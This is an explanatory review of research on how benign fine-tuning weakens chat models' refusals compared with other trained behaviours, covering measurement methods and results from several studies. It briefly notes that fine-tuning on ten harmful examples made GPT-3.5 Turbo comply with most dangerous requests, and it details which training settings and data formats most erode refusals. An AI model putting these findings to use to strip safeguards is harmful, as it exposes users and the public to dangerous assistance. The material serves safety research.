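# Does harmless fine-tuning erode safety faster than other trained behaviours?

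## Benign fine-tuning and how loss of a trained behaviour is measured

A chat model is a language model that developers have trained to follow instructions, format its answers readably, decline requests for dangerous help and express more or less confidence in what it states. Companies and researchers often train such a model further on legal questions, medical texts or a general collection of instructions and answers to make it better at some job. This further training is benign fine-tuning if the data has no harmful content and nobody intends to weaken the model's safety. It can damage behaviours unrelated to the new job because it changes the same weights, the billions of adjustable numbers inside the network, that hold everything the model learned before.

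Researchers have studied this kind of damage since at least 1989. Catastrophic forgetting is a large loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on something new, and *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) cites Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen's 1989 chapter, *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks*, as an early source. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) treats forgetting as a change in a model's outputs on the data it saw earlier.

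Research on lost refusals has developed largely separately from that work. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) offered two explanations for why benign fine-tuning reduces safety. The model may catastrophically forget its safety training, or helpfulness and harmlessness may be in tension, so that training a model to help makes it less likely to decline. If plain forgetting is the cause, other behaviours trained at the same time should be lost along with refusals, whereas under the tension account refusals could be lost while the others remain. To tell which is right, researchers have to track refusals and other trained behaviours through the same fine-tuning run and put very different scores on one scale.

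### What post-training adds

Training first adjusts a network's weights to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across an enormous amount of text. The result is a base model, which continues text but usually does not answer it. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives an example in which Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base is prompted with an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model correctly supplies George W. Bush, but it has not learned to stop there and continues with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and a convention on plant varieties.

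Models acquire habits of this kind in post-training, which turns a base model into a chat model. Lambert divides post-training into three methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains to reproduce example answers token by token, and learns formatting and the beginnings of instruction following. Preference fine-tuning uses judgements about which of several answers people prefer, and mostly shapes style. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gives the model problems whose answers a program can check, and rewards correct answers. Refusals also come from post-training. Developers include safety data, and the model learns to identify some requests as harmful and refuse them. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) call this pattern a refusal mechanism in *HarmBench*.

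Models learn to refuse requests, follow instructions and format answers late in training, after the base model has learned most of what it knows. If refusals turn out to be more fragile than knowledge of history, the reason could be that they concern safety, or merely that they were learned last. It is therefore better to compare refusals with another behaviour learned late, such as instruction following.

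### Steps, epochs and learning rates

Most benign fine-tuning is SFT again, with new examples. For a prompt x and an example answer made of tokens y_1, y_2 and so on, the training minimises a loss

L = − Σ_t log p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1)).

At each position in the answer, the model assigns a probability to the actual next token, and the loss is large where that probability is small. A program called the optimiser uses the gradient to find the small change to the weights that would lower the loss fastest, and moves the weights in that direction. The learning rate sets the size of the move. In the simplest version, the new weights are the old weights minus the learning rate times the gradient. Common optimisers such as AdamW rescale the gradient first, but the learning rate still scales the move.

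At each step of fine-tuning, the optimiser averages the gradients from a small batch of examples and updates the model's weights once. The number of examples in each batch is the batch size, and one pass through the whole dataset is an epoch. The number of steps is therefore the number of epochs times the number of examples in the dataset, divided by the batch size. With 50,000 examples, one epoch takes about 391 steps at a batch size of 128 and 3,125 steps at a batch size of 16, so "one epoch of fine-tuning" can change the weights by very different amounts.

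Learning rate and step count also trade off against each other. At a rate of zero, the model learns nothing and forgets nothing, which *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) describes as the limiting case. At a small rate, the model needs many steps to learn the new task, and smaller batches help because they fit more steps into the same number of epochs. The rate also usually changes during a run. Joshi and colleagues raise it over the first tenth of the run and then lower it along a cosine curve, so the rate they quote is the peak.

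Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), described in *LoRA* (2021), freezes the original weights and trains small matrices beside them. For a weight matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, LoRA adds a product BA, where B has 4,096 rows and, say, 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. The layer then computes with W + BA. W has about 16.8 million entries, while B and A together have 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Because the trainable parameters are so different, learning rates for LoRA and full fine-tuning are not directly comparable. Qi and colleagues followed the recommended settings for each method and, on the same harmless dataset, used 2 × 10⁻⁵ for full fine-tuning and 10⁻⁴ for LoRA.

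### The behaviours and their tests

Five tests come up again and again in this research.

- HarmBench measures the share of test prompts that draw a specified harmful behaviour out of a model, from a list of 510 behaviours (400 of them text-only) that Mazeika and colleagues put together.
- WildGuardTest, from Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WildGuard*, measures whether a model refuses harmful prompts and answers harmless ones, over 1,725 items.
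- WildJailbreak, from *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), measures the same thing when the prompts use jailbreak tactics, the tricks by which users try to get round a refusal.
- IFEval, from Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, measures how many explicit constraints a model obeys, such as a word limit or a ban on commas, over 541 prompts.
- Expected calibration error measures the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

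Formatting and multi-turn consistency have no single standard test. In their CapTrack suite, Thede and colleagues sort behaviour into what a model can do, what it does by default and how it carries out instructions. They measure formatting partly by the share of answers that a program can parse in the required layout. They measure multi-turn consistency by scoring the later turns of a conversation, where the model has to keep track of what came before.

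Refusal is hard to score. Rao and colleagues point out that a harmless answer is not the same as a refusal. If someone asks how to kill a Python process (a running computer program), a correct answer and a mistaken refusal are both harmless, so a judge that looks only for harm cannot separate them. A badly fine-tuned model might also respond to a request for bomb instructions with gibberish, which neither refuses nor helps. A test of refusal would record lost safety there, while a test of harmful compliance, the share of harmful requests that a model answers with the help the user wanted, would not. For this reason alone, two studies can fine-tune the same model and report different amounts of damage. Where an answer is cut off can also change the score, so Mazeika and colleagues fix the length at 512 tokens.

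Instruction following has a subtler version of this problem. Zhou and colleagues score each answer strictly, using the exact text the model wrote, and loosely, also accepting an answer that passes after a program strips out asterisks, the opening line or the closing line. If the instruction is to end an email with a certain postscript and the model puts the postscript in bold, the strict check can fail the answer while the loose check accepts it. Fine-tuning that changes only how often a model uses bold type or opens with a cheerful remark can therefore shift the strict score without much change in its ability to follow instructions. Loose scoring can also wrongly pass an answer, since removing a line may bring an overlong answer under its word limit. Scores also depend on whether a study counts single instructions or whole prompts, because missing one of three constraints fails the whole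 prompt.

Calibration is the odd one out, since a model can be well calibrated and mostly wrong. The idea, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) has it, is that of all the cases to which a model gives a 30% chance, about 30% should turn out true. To compute expected calibration error, researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, as in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), and compare the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy there. The formula in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) weights each bin by its share of the answers:

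ECE = Σ_i (|B_i| / N) · |acc(B_i) − conf(B_i)|,

where B_i is a bin, |B_i| is the number of answers in it and N is the total. Take 100 answers. In 60 of them the model is 90% confident, and 45 of those (75%) are right. In the other 40 it is 60% confident, and 24 (60%) are right. The error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. Lower is better, and zero is perfect.

### Scores, floors and the retained share

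Suppose fine-tuning lowers one behaviour's score from 90 to 72 and another's from 40 to 32. The first looks much more fragile in percentage points, because it lost 18 and the second lost 8. In relative terms they look the same, because each lost 20% of its starting score. Both measures ignore the floor, which is the score a model would get if it had lost the behaviour altogether. On a test with two options per question, the floor is 50 if the model guesses.

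The retained share takes the floor into account. Write s_0 for the score before fine-tuning, s_t for the score after t steps and f for the floor. Then

R(t) = (s_t − f) / (s_0 − f).

R is 1 when the model has kept all of the behaviour and 0 when its score has fallen to the floor. If the first behaviour has a floor of 50, the model has kept 22 of the 40 points it could have lost, so R is 0.55. If the second has a floor of 0, the model has kept 32 of 40, so R is 0.80.

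| | Before | After | Points lost | Relative loss | Floor | Behaviour lost (1 − R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First behaviour | 90 | 72 | 18 | 20% | 50 | 45% |
| Second behaviour | 40 | 32 | 8 | 20% | 0 | 20% |

Studies of forgetting mostly report one of the cruder measures. Joshi and colleagues report changes in percentage points, and Thede and colleagues report changes relative to the original model, which in effect assumes that every floor is zero.

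The floor depends on the test. On a four-option multiple-choice test, it is 25%. On a test made up only of harmful requests, it is zero, the refusal rate of a model that never refuses. But some safety tests include harmless prompts and give credit for answering them. The WildJailbreak test set has 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones, according to *Tulu 3* (2024), so a model that answers everything scores 210 out of 2,210, or 9.5%. IFEval's floor is also above zero, because a model that ignores a limit of 487 words will often stay under it by accident. Researchers could estimate this floor by deleting the constraints from the prompts and scoring the answers as if the constraints were still there.

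Expected calibration error has no obvious floor. A model that could no longer distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, and reported the same confidence every time, would still get a perfect score if that confidence equalled its average accuracy. Reporting the change in calibration separately is safer than forcing it into the formula.

The retained share, R, is very noisy when the starting behaviour is weak. If a model starts only 10 points above the floor, a sampling error of 2 points in the later score moves R by 0.2. R can also fall below zero, for instance when a damaged model stops producing answers that the scoring program can read. Because R is based only on scores, it can't show whether fine-tuning erased the behaviour or suppressed it while leaving the underlying information in the network.

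### Three meanings of "faster"

"Safety erodes faster than instruction following" could mean three things, and each needs its own experiment. Refusals may have declined more by the end of the same run, which researchers check by testing the model before and after. Refusals may fall below some level after fewer steps, which researchers check by saving copies of the model along the way, called checkpoints, and testing each one. Or refusals may fall below that level at a lower learning rate, which researchers check by repeating the run at several rates and finding the lowest one that causes the drop.

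Different measures of which behaviour erodes faster can give different answers. In a hypothetical run, the retained share of refusals drops to 0.7 within 50 steps and then holds steady, while that of instruction following falls evenly to 0.5 at step 1,000. Instruction following has lost more by the end, but refusals fall below 0.8 first, since instruction following takes about 400 steps to get that low. If the threshold is 0.6 instead, only instruction following crosses it. A study's first checkpoint at step 400 would come too late to capture the early drop, and would show only that refusals were somewhat lower at that point.

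Marek and colleagues observe that when the learning rate is small, halving it roughly doubles the number of steps needed to reach the same loss, because the model follows nearly the same path at half the speed. The learning rate times the number of steps, τ, therefore measures distance along the path. Suppose a behaviour first falls below the chosen level at τ*. At a fixed rate η, this happens after τ*/η steps. In runs of a fixed length T, it happens once the rate reaches τ*/T. In both cases the behaviour with the smaller τ* is lost first, so at small learning rates, varying the steps and varying the rate should rank the behaviours in the same order.

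The argument fails at high learning rates. Large updates overshoot, and the model can end up with weights that no slow run would have reached. If refusals survive a long run at a low rate but collapse in a short run at a high one, the size of the individual updates probably caused the loss, which could not be seen from the number of steps alone.

### Rehearsed, absent and contradicted behaviours

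Even with a well-chosen measure, a comparison between behaviours can be unfair because the new data treats them differently. The data may rehearse a behaviour by including more examples of it, leave it absent by including no example that calls for it, or contradict it by showing the opposite. Researchers sometimes use rehearsal deliberately to prevent forgetting. Marek and colleagues, for example, study "replay", which adds old data, or text the model generates as a substitute, to the new training.

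Harmless fine-tuning data can give a model far more practice at helping than at refusing. Alpaca, a dataset used throughout this research, contains 52,000 instructions with answers generated by an older OpenAI model, and nearly all of it is ordinary help. Qi and colleagues searched it for phrases typical of safety-related answers and removed the 1,902 examples that matched, under 4% of the total, before training on the rest. They also removed 387 examples from Dolly, a similar collection of about 15,000 items written by employees of the software company Databricks. The remaining Alpaca data contains about 50,000 examples of helpful answering and almost no refusals. If a model trained on it stays helpful but loses some refusals, this could show that safety is fragile, but it could equally show only the uncontroversial point that practice preserves a behaviour.

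Other behaviours relate differently to the fine-tuning data. Qi and colleagues put a single exchange in each training example, so their data contains no examples of multi-turn consistency. A dataset of short, plain answers contradicts the habits of a model that tends to use headings and bullet points. It would be odd to call a fall in that model's formatting score forgetting, because the model would have learned the style of its new training data.

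Which label fits refusals is debatable. No example in the filtered Alpaca shows a model helping with a crime, so on a literal reading refusals are absent. But every example shows a model doing what the user asked, and a network might learn the wider lesson that it should always do what the user asks, which contradicts refusing. Qi and colleagues' two explanations differ in much the same way. Forgetting fits the literal reading, and the tension between helpfulness and harmlessness fits the wider one.

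The most informative comparison would be between refusals and another behaviour that was added equally late in training and is equally absent from the new data. If refusals still had the lower retained share, that would be evidence of a weakness specific to safety. It would not be conclusive, because developers may have trained the two behaviours to different strengths, and outsiders often cannot check. *WildTeaming at Scale* noted in 2024 that the developers of leading models did not release their safety training data even when they released the weights.

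## Llama-2-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuned on Alpaca and Dolly

In 2023, Qi and colleagues tested what happens to a safe chat model when customers can fine-tune it. Their experiment led to the question of whether safety erodes faster than other trained behaviours. Much of their work concerned deliberate attacks, in which fine-tuning on ten harmful examples made GPT-3.5 Turbo fully answer almost nine in ten dangerous requests. But refusals also weakened when they fine-tuned on entirely harmless data.

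The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Meta had released Llama-2's weights, so the researchers controlled its training. They followed Meta's recommended recipe of full fine-tuning for one epoch, with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 128. OpenAI had not released GPT-3.5 Turbo's weights, and customers could only upload data and choose the number of epochs. The researchers trained both models on the filtered Alpaca and Dolly datasets, which contain instructions for many kinds of task. They also attached an image encoder to Llama-2 and then trained it on LLaVA-Instruct, a set of 80,000 images paired with instructions.

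To test safety, Qi and colleagues wrote 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories in Meta's and OpenAI's lists of prohibited uses. GPT-4 rated every answer from 1 (the model declines) to 5 (it does everything the user asked). The average rating is the harmfulness score, and the share of answers rated 5 is the harmfulness rate. The rate excludes vague or partial help, which gets a 4 or less. GPT-4 ranked a sample of 400 answers much as human raters did (rank correlation of 0.84).

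| Model | Data | Harmfulness score before | After | Harmfulness rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 1.29 | 2.47 | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 1.25 | 2.11 | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 1.05 | 1.79 | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 1.05 | 1.61 | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 1.05 | 1.95 | 0% | 18.8% |

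The starting rates differ a little because each dataset came with its own system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's message. With 330 test prompts, a rate near 16% has a sampling error of about 2 percentage points. The increases are far larger than that, but the gap between Alpaca and Dolly on Llama-2 might not appear again if the experiment were repeated. Llama-2 still did not fully comply with more than four in five harmful requests.

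The loss of safety also came quickly, within one epoch of the filtered Dolly, which is only about 114 steps at a batch size of 128. The researchers tested no earlier checkpoint, so we can't tell from these runs whether most of the loss came in the first 10 steps or built up evenly.

Of the 11 categories, malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning consistently showed greater losses than the rest, in both models and on every harmless dataset. Qi and colleagues suggest that the developers' safety data may have covered some categories better than others, or that the cause may lie in the pre-training text. Either way, giving a single speed at which "refusal" erodes is a little misleading, because a test made up of malware and fraud requests would show a faster loss than a test of less vulnerable categories, on the same model after the same training.

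### Learning rate, batch size and epochs

Qi and colleagues repeated the Alpaca run on Llama-2 with a higher learning rate and with smaller batches. These are the harmfulness rates after one epoch:

| Learning rate | Batch size 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 23.6% | 20.6% | 15.8% | 16.1% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 46.4% | 37.9% | 31.5% | 34.2% |

The higher learning rate roughly doubled the harm at every batch size. Smaller batches also increased harm, although at the lower learning rate, batch sizes of 64 and 128 differed by only one prompt out of 330. The researchers tentatively attribute both effects to larger, less stable updates.

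Another comparison in their data supports the idea that update size matters. Three epochs at the lower rate, with batches of 128, gave a harmfulness rate of 16.7%. If only learning rate times steps mattered, that run should have done about as much damage as one epoch at the higher rate, since the products are 0.023 and 0.020 (assuming constant rates). It did half as much. The comparison is imperfect because the longer run saw the same examples three times, but it suggests that 5 × 10⁻⁵ is already too high for a fast run and a slow run to follow the same path.

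Training for longer did not reliably increase harmfulness. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate on Alpaca fell from 31.8% after one epoch to 27.3% after three and 23.0% after five. Qi and colleagues think overfitting probably made the model worse at everything, including answering harmful requests. They also scored the answers by keyword, counting any answer without a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" as harmful, however clumsy it was. That rate fell too, from 44.6% to 37.3%, so the model may also have started refusing some requests again.

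Using LoRA did not prevent the loss of safety. Llama-2 reached 25.2% after LoRA training on Alpaca, against 16.1% after full fine-tuning. Batch size could account for most of the difference, since the LoRA run used a batch size of 16 and full fine-tuning at the same batch size gave 23.6%.

### What the study measured besides safety

None of this shows that safety eroded faster than anything else. Qi and colleagues report only one test of another skill after training on harmless data, and it covers GPT-3.5 Turbo but not Llama-2. In that test, reported in an appendix, the model's score on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn conversations that a language model grades from 1 to 10, fell from 8.00 to 6.68 after one epoch of Alpaca.

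After fine-tuning, the share of harmful requests that GPT-3.5 Turbo did not fully answer fell from 94.5% to 68.2%. With a floor of zero, the retained share is 0.72. Its MT-Bench score fell from 8.00 to 6.68. With the lowest possible grade of 1 as the floor, the retained share is (6.68 − 1) / (8.00 − 1), or 0.81, so by this rough comparison safety declined more than MT-Bench performance.

But a model that had lost all its conversational polish would not score 1. Alpaca-13b, an older Llama model whose only chat training was on Alpaca, scored 4.53. With that as the floor, the retained share for MT-Bench drops to 0.62 and the order reverses. Any floor above about 3.3 would also reverse it. Alpaca-13b is a weaker model than GPT-3.5 Turbo, so 4.53 is only a stand-in, but there is no obviously better number. The study's one direct comparison is therefore compatible with either answer.

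MT-Bench scores are also hard to compare with refusals, because they reflect both late-trained habits, such as keeping track of a conversation, and knowledge and reasoning from pre-training. Alpaca's answers, written by an older model, also directly change the late-trained habits by teaching a cruder way of doing the same job. Qi and colleagues expected the drop for much this reason, since GPT-3.5 Turbo had already been trained with better instruction data and reinforcement learning from human feedback. Its MT-Bench score may have fallen partly because it learned to imitate worse answers.

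"Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!" proposes two causes of lost refusals, forgetting and the tension between helpfulness and harmlessness, but reports no experiment that separates them. The closest experiment tested a remedy, mixing examples of refusals into Alpaca before training GPT-3.5 Turbo. The harmfulness rate was 31.8% without these examples, 21.8% with 250, 19.7% with 500 and 22.1% with 1,000. Both explanations predict an improvement, because the examples could preserve refusals the model would otherwise forget, or teach it an exception if it is learning to do whatever users ask.

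### Were the training settings to blame?

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, argue that poor training settings cause much of the damage and that benign fine-tuning need not harm safety much. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on Dolly and Alpaca while varying the learning rate, batch size and gradient accumulation. Gradient accumulation adds up the gradients from several batches before each update, so it works like a larger batch. When gentler settings slowed learning, they trained for more epochs. To measure safety, they calculated the share of 520 harmful prompts from AdvBench, a public test set, that the model answered without a refusal phrase.

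They also tried averaging the weights. After each step, the method updates a running average of the weights,

new average = η × old average + (1 − η) × current weights,

where η sets how strongly the earlier weights hold the model back. The aim is to stop the model moving abruptly away from where it started.

| Data | Training | Answers without a refusal | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | Standard | 15.96% | 4.46 |
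| Dolly | Best settings | 4.62% | 4.89 |
| Dolly | Weight averaging | 2.70% | 4.33 |
| Alpaca | Standard | 18.46% | 4.98 |
| Alpaca | Best settings | 8.08% | 4.67 |
| Alpaca | Weight averaging | 3.08% | 5.38 |

Better settings clearly helped, with little apparent loss in MT-Bench score. But the study is weaker than it looks as a correction to the 2023 result. Kim and colleagues describe their standard run as using the earlier study's settings, but they trained with 8 examples on each of two GPUs, whereas Qi and colleagues used batches of 128. The 2023 paper also reports a keyword-scored AdvBench result of 5.2% for Llama-2 after Alpaca, which is lower than the 8.08% that Kim and colleagues reached with their best settings. So the improvement from about 16% to 5% is largely a recovery from small batches, which the 2023 sweep had already found to be harmful. The model that scored 5.2% on AdvBench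 scored 16.1% on the 330 prompts with GPT-4 as judge, which suggests that good settings leave more damage than AdvBench can detect.

Other tests by Kim and colleagues suggest the same. On WildJailbreak's jailbreak prompts, the best settings for fine-tuning on Dolly lowered the rate of harmful answers only from 57.5% to 48.9%. The score on WildJailbreak's harmless prompts also fell, from 80.5% to 74.8%, so part of the safety gain may have come from the model becoming less helpful in general. Weight averaging did better, with a harmful answer rate of 37.3% on the jailbreak prompts and a score of 80.0% on the harmless ones.

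The claim that utility survived also needs care, because it rests on a comparison with standard fine-tuning, not with the original chat model. Qi and colleagues list an official MT-Bench score of 6.27 for Llama-2-7b-Chat before any fine-tuning. If that is roughly right for Kim and colleagues' later study as well, their standard Dolly model kept about 66% of the original model's MT-Bench score, measured above a floor of 1, while still refusing 84% of the AdvBench prompts. Fine-tuning would therefore have harmed conversation more than refusals, though this is only suggestive because the two scores come from different judges. MT-Bench is also noisy here. Kim and colleagues list both 3.88 and 4.46 for what appears to be the same standard Dolly run, a gap larger than the supposed benefit of better settings.

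Their strongest evidence that safety is more fragile comes from an experiment without any fine-tuning. They added random noise to all the weights of Llama-2 in increasing amounts. At a standard deviation of 0.004, the model had stopped refusing, while its MT-Bench score was still declining slowly. They infer that safety has a narrower basin than general helpfulness, where a basin is the region around a model's weights in which an ability stays nearly unchanged. Safety did fail first under random noise, but it may not fail first in training, because gradients move the weights in particular directions rather than in all of them. Keyword scoring also counts gibberish as a harmful answer, which would make safety appear to vanish sooner as the model begins to break down.

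Kim and colleagues penalised large changes to the weights during fine-tuning, but harmful answers fell only from 15.96% to 14.42% after Dolly and did not change after Alpaca. This suggests that distance from the original weights was not the main cause of the safety loss. The choice of data had a much larger effect. Training on 15,000 examples from ORCA, another harmless instruction collection, led to no harmful answers on AdvBench and a better MT-Bench score than standard training on Dolly.

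### How much the measurements vary

All these comparisons assume that repeating a run would give about the same safety score. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on equal-sized samples of Alpaca and Dolly for five epochs, and repeated each run with five random seeds, which fix the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. They then tested the checkpoints on SORRY-Bench, which has 440 unsafe requests in 44 categories.

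Fine-tuning raised harmful compliance in every case, replicating the basic finding from 2023, but the size of the increase was much less certain. In the most extreme case, Llama after four epochs of Dolly complied with 73% or 82% of the requests, depending on the random seed. Repeated tests of a single model also gave different results when it generated text with some randomness, as deployed chat models do, and the spread was generally wider after fine-tuning than before. It is somewhat unclear how safe the two models were before fine-tuning, because Fraser and colleagues describe them as instruction-tuned but link to the versions without chat training.

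As a control, they kept the questions from Dolly and Alpaca but trained Llama on its own answers to them. Harmful compliance ended up only slightly above its starting level, far below the result with the original answers. Every example still showed a model doing what the user asked, so if training on such examples destroyed refusals, harmful compliance should have risen more. This is only weak evidence against the tension account, because a model already gives high probability to its own answers, and training on them barely changes the weights.

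Language is a larger source of variation than the seed. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, wrote 1,000 harmless examples in the style of Dolly, translated them into eight other languages, and used LoRA to fine-tune six small models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They evaluated 357 models in all, with SORRY-Bench in English and in the language of training. These are some of their results for English and Hindi after one epoch:

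| Model | Trained in | Tested in | Harmful compliance before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | English | English | 30.2% | 65.5% |
| Gemma-3-1B | Hindi | English | 30.2% | 76.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | English | English | 34.5% | 38.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Hindi | English | 34.5% | 50.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Hindi | Hindi | 23.0% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Hindi | English | 83.2% | 36.5% |

The Llama model trained in Hindi became less safe in English and apparently safer in Hindi. That gain depended on the scaling factor by which LoRA multiplies its added matrices. When Hawkins and colleagues cut the factor from 8 to 2, harmful compliance in Hindi rose slightly, to 25.3%. Qwen's fall in harmful compliance probably doesn't reflect better safety, because the model also answered fewer harmless requests and seemed to be degrading generally. Across the study, harmful compliance often fell to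 zero after five epochs, which Hawkins and colleagues also attributed to the models collapsing.

Scores on TinyMMLU, a shortened multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, had no consistent relation to safety. As compliance rose, scores tended to rise in Gemma-3-1B and fall in Llama-3.2-1B. Lost refusals are therefore unlikely to be just one symptom of a model getting worse at everything. But this is only weak evidence about whether refusals are more fragile than other late-trained behaviours, because TinyMMLU mostly tests what a model learned in pre-training.

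The choice of test is another source of disagreement. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) combines prompts from several safety benchmarks with different automatic judges, and finds that changing either the prompts or the judge can change the conclusions about fine-tuning.

Variation this large makes it hard to tell which behaviour fails first. If, for illustration, the model had refused 40% of the requests at the start, the Llama runs that ended at 73% and 82% compliance would have retained 0.68 and 0.45 of their refusals, respectively. If the retained share for instruction following were 0.55, a researcher using the first run's seed would report that refusals are the more durable behaviour, and one using the second run's seed would report the opposite.

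Noise can also make one behaviour seem to erode faster than another. Suppose two behaviours decline at the same rate, and a study tests both at 20 checkpoints and records when each first falls below 0.8. The behaviour with the noisier score will tend to cross first, because one unlucky measurement is enough. If fine-tuning widens the spread of safety scores, as in the runs by Fraser and colleagues, noise alone could make refusals appear to fail early. Requiring a score to stay below the threshold for several checkpoints would reduce the problem.

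It would help more to test both behaviours on the same checkpoints, over several seeds, and compare them within each run. A seed that pushes the weights unusually far may lower both scores, so some of the noise would cancel in the comparison. Qi and colleagues varied the learning rate without testing other skills, but later sweeps test those skills alongside safety. Extra seeds would not settle a case like the Hindi-trained Llama, because the two tests give conflicting results on whether its refusals eroded.

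## Refusal over 200 training steps in eight chat models

Whether harmless fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals depends heavily on the form of the training data. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models on five harmless datasets and examined the models' answers and internal states.

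Seven of the models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, come from the Llama, Qwen, Ministral, Gemma and OLMo families. The eighth, Qwen3-30B-A3B, is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. The researchers trained every model on every dataset with LoRA, using three random seeds, for a total of 120 runs. Each run lasted 200 steps with a batch size of 8, or 1,600 examples, and a peak learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴. They also did 18 runs of full fine-tuning on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵.

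Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca (programming requests) contain open-ended instructions. The other two datasets, GSM8K (school maths problems) and MedQA (medical exam questions), contain tasks with definite answers.

Each finished model answered 288 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench. Two language-model judges sorted the answers into refusals, deflections (such as a lecture), compliance and incoherent text, so gibberish does not count as lost safety. The judges agreed on whether an answer complied in 98.7% of cases for the LoRA runs and 93.3% for full fine-tuning. Partial help counts as compliance, so the rates are not directly comparable with those from the 2023 experiments on Llama-2-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which counted only full help.

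The table gives harmful compliance in per cent, with the lowest and highest of the three LoRA runs.

| Model | Before | Alpaca | Dolly | Code-Alpaca | GSM8K | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7 | 34.4–59.0 | 34.0–57.6 | 35.8–42.7 | 0.3 | 1.0–1.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1 | 24.7–26.4 | 24.7–32.3 | 23.3–33.7 | 2.8–3.5 | 1.4–3.8 |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3 | 63.5–67.7 | 46.2–51.7 | 77.4–91.7 | 21.9–25.0 | 22.6–28.1 |
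| Gemma-3-12B | 7.3 | 18.1–23.6 | 9.7–18.1 | 13.9–15.3 | 4.5–5.9 | 1.7–4.2 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1.0 | 19.4–29.2 | 29.2–47.6 | 6.9–11.8 | 24.3–35.8 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.4 | 16.3–24.0 | 11.1–19.1 | 10.1–35.8 | 0.7–1.7 | 1.0–1.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1 | 13.2–21.9 | 16.3–21.9 | 13.9–16.7 | 0.3–1.0 | 0.3–0.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.7 | 16.7–21.9 | 11.1–17.4 | 18.1–20.5 | 1.0–2.1 | 0.3–2.8 |

Cao and colleagues count refusal as weakened if harmful compliance rose by at least 10 points. The seven main models had 21 LoRA runs on each dataset, and refusal weakened in all 21 Alpaca runs, 18 of the Dolly runs and 15 of the Code-Alpaca runs. The median rise in harmful compliance was 22 points for both Alpaca and Dolly, and 15 for Code-Alpaca. GSM8K and MedQA mostly left harmful compliance within a few points of where it started, except in OLMo-2-13B, where GSM8K raised it by 23 to 35 points. Full fine-tuning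 on the open-ended instructions weakened refusal more than LoRA did, with harmful compliance of 53.5% to 84.4% in Llama and 40.6% to 70.8% in Qwen3-8B.

The seed also affected refusal. Runs on the same model and data typically differed by about 5 points, and by as much as 26 for Qwen3-14B on Code-Alpaca.

### Instruction-style and task-style data

The datasets differ in subject as well as form, so these runs alone can't show which of the two matters. Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Do as I Do (Safely)*, kept the subject and changed the form. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat with LoRA on seven task datasets, including true-or-false questions, maths problems and multiple-choice exams. After training on any of these in the usual format, the model complied with no AdvBench prompts. The researchers then had another language model rewrite each question as a command and each answer as a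 full sentence. After training on the rewritten data, harmful compliance reached 64% for PIQA (questions about everyday physical tasks), 39% for WinoGrande (a test of common sense), 13% for the MMLU exam and 2% for GSM8K.

The rewritten data did this with much less training. For WinoGrande, the model saw about 100 rewritten examples, against 10,234 in the usual format.

Eiras and colleagues also contrast their 0% with the higher rates that the 2023 experiments found after fine-tuning on Alpaca and Dolly. That contrast is unreliable because the 2023 experiments used different prompts, a different judge and full fine-tuning. Eiras and colleagues also used a LoRA learning rate only a tenth of the one Cao and colleagues used. The comparison between the usual and rewritten formats is much better evidence that form matters, because both used the same model, learning rate and judge.

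In seven of the eight models, 200 steps of maths problems eroded refusal less than 200 steps of Alpaca did. Both kinds of data contain few or no refusals, so if refusal faded only for lack of practice, they should have eroded it about equally. Instruction-style data therefore seems to train models against refusing in a way that ordinary task data does not, perhaps by teaching them to do whatever a request asks.

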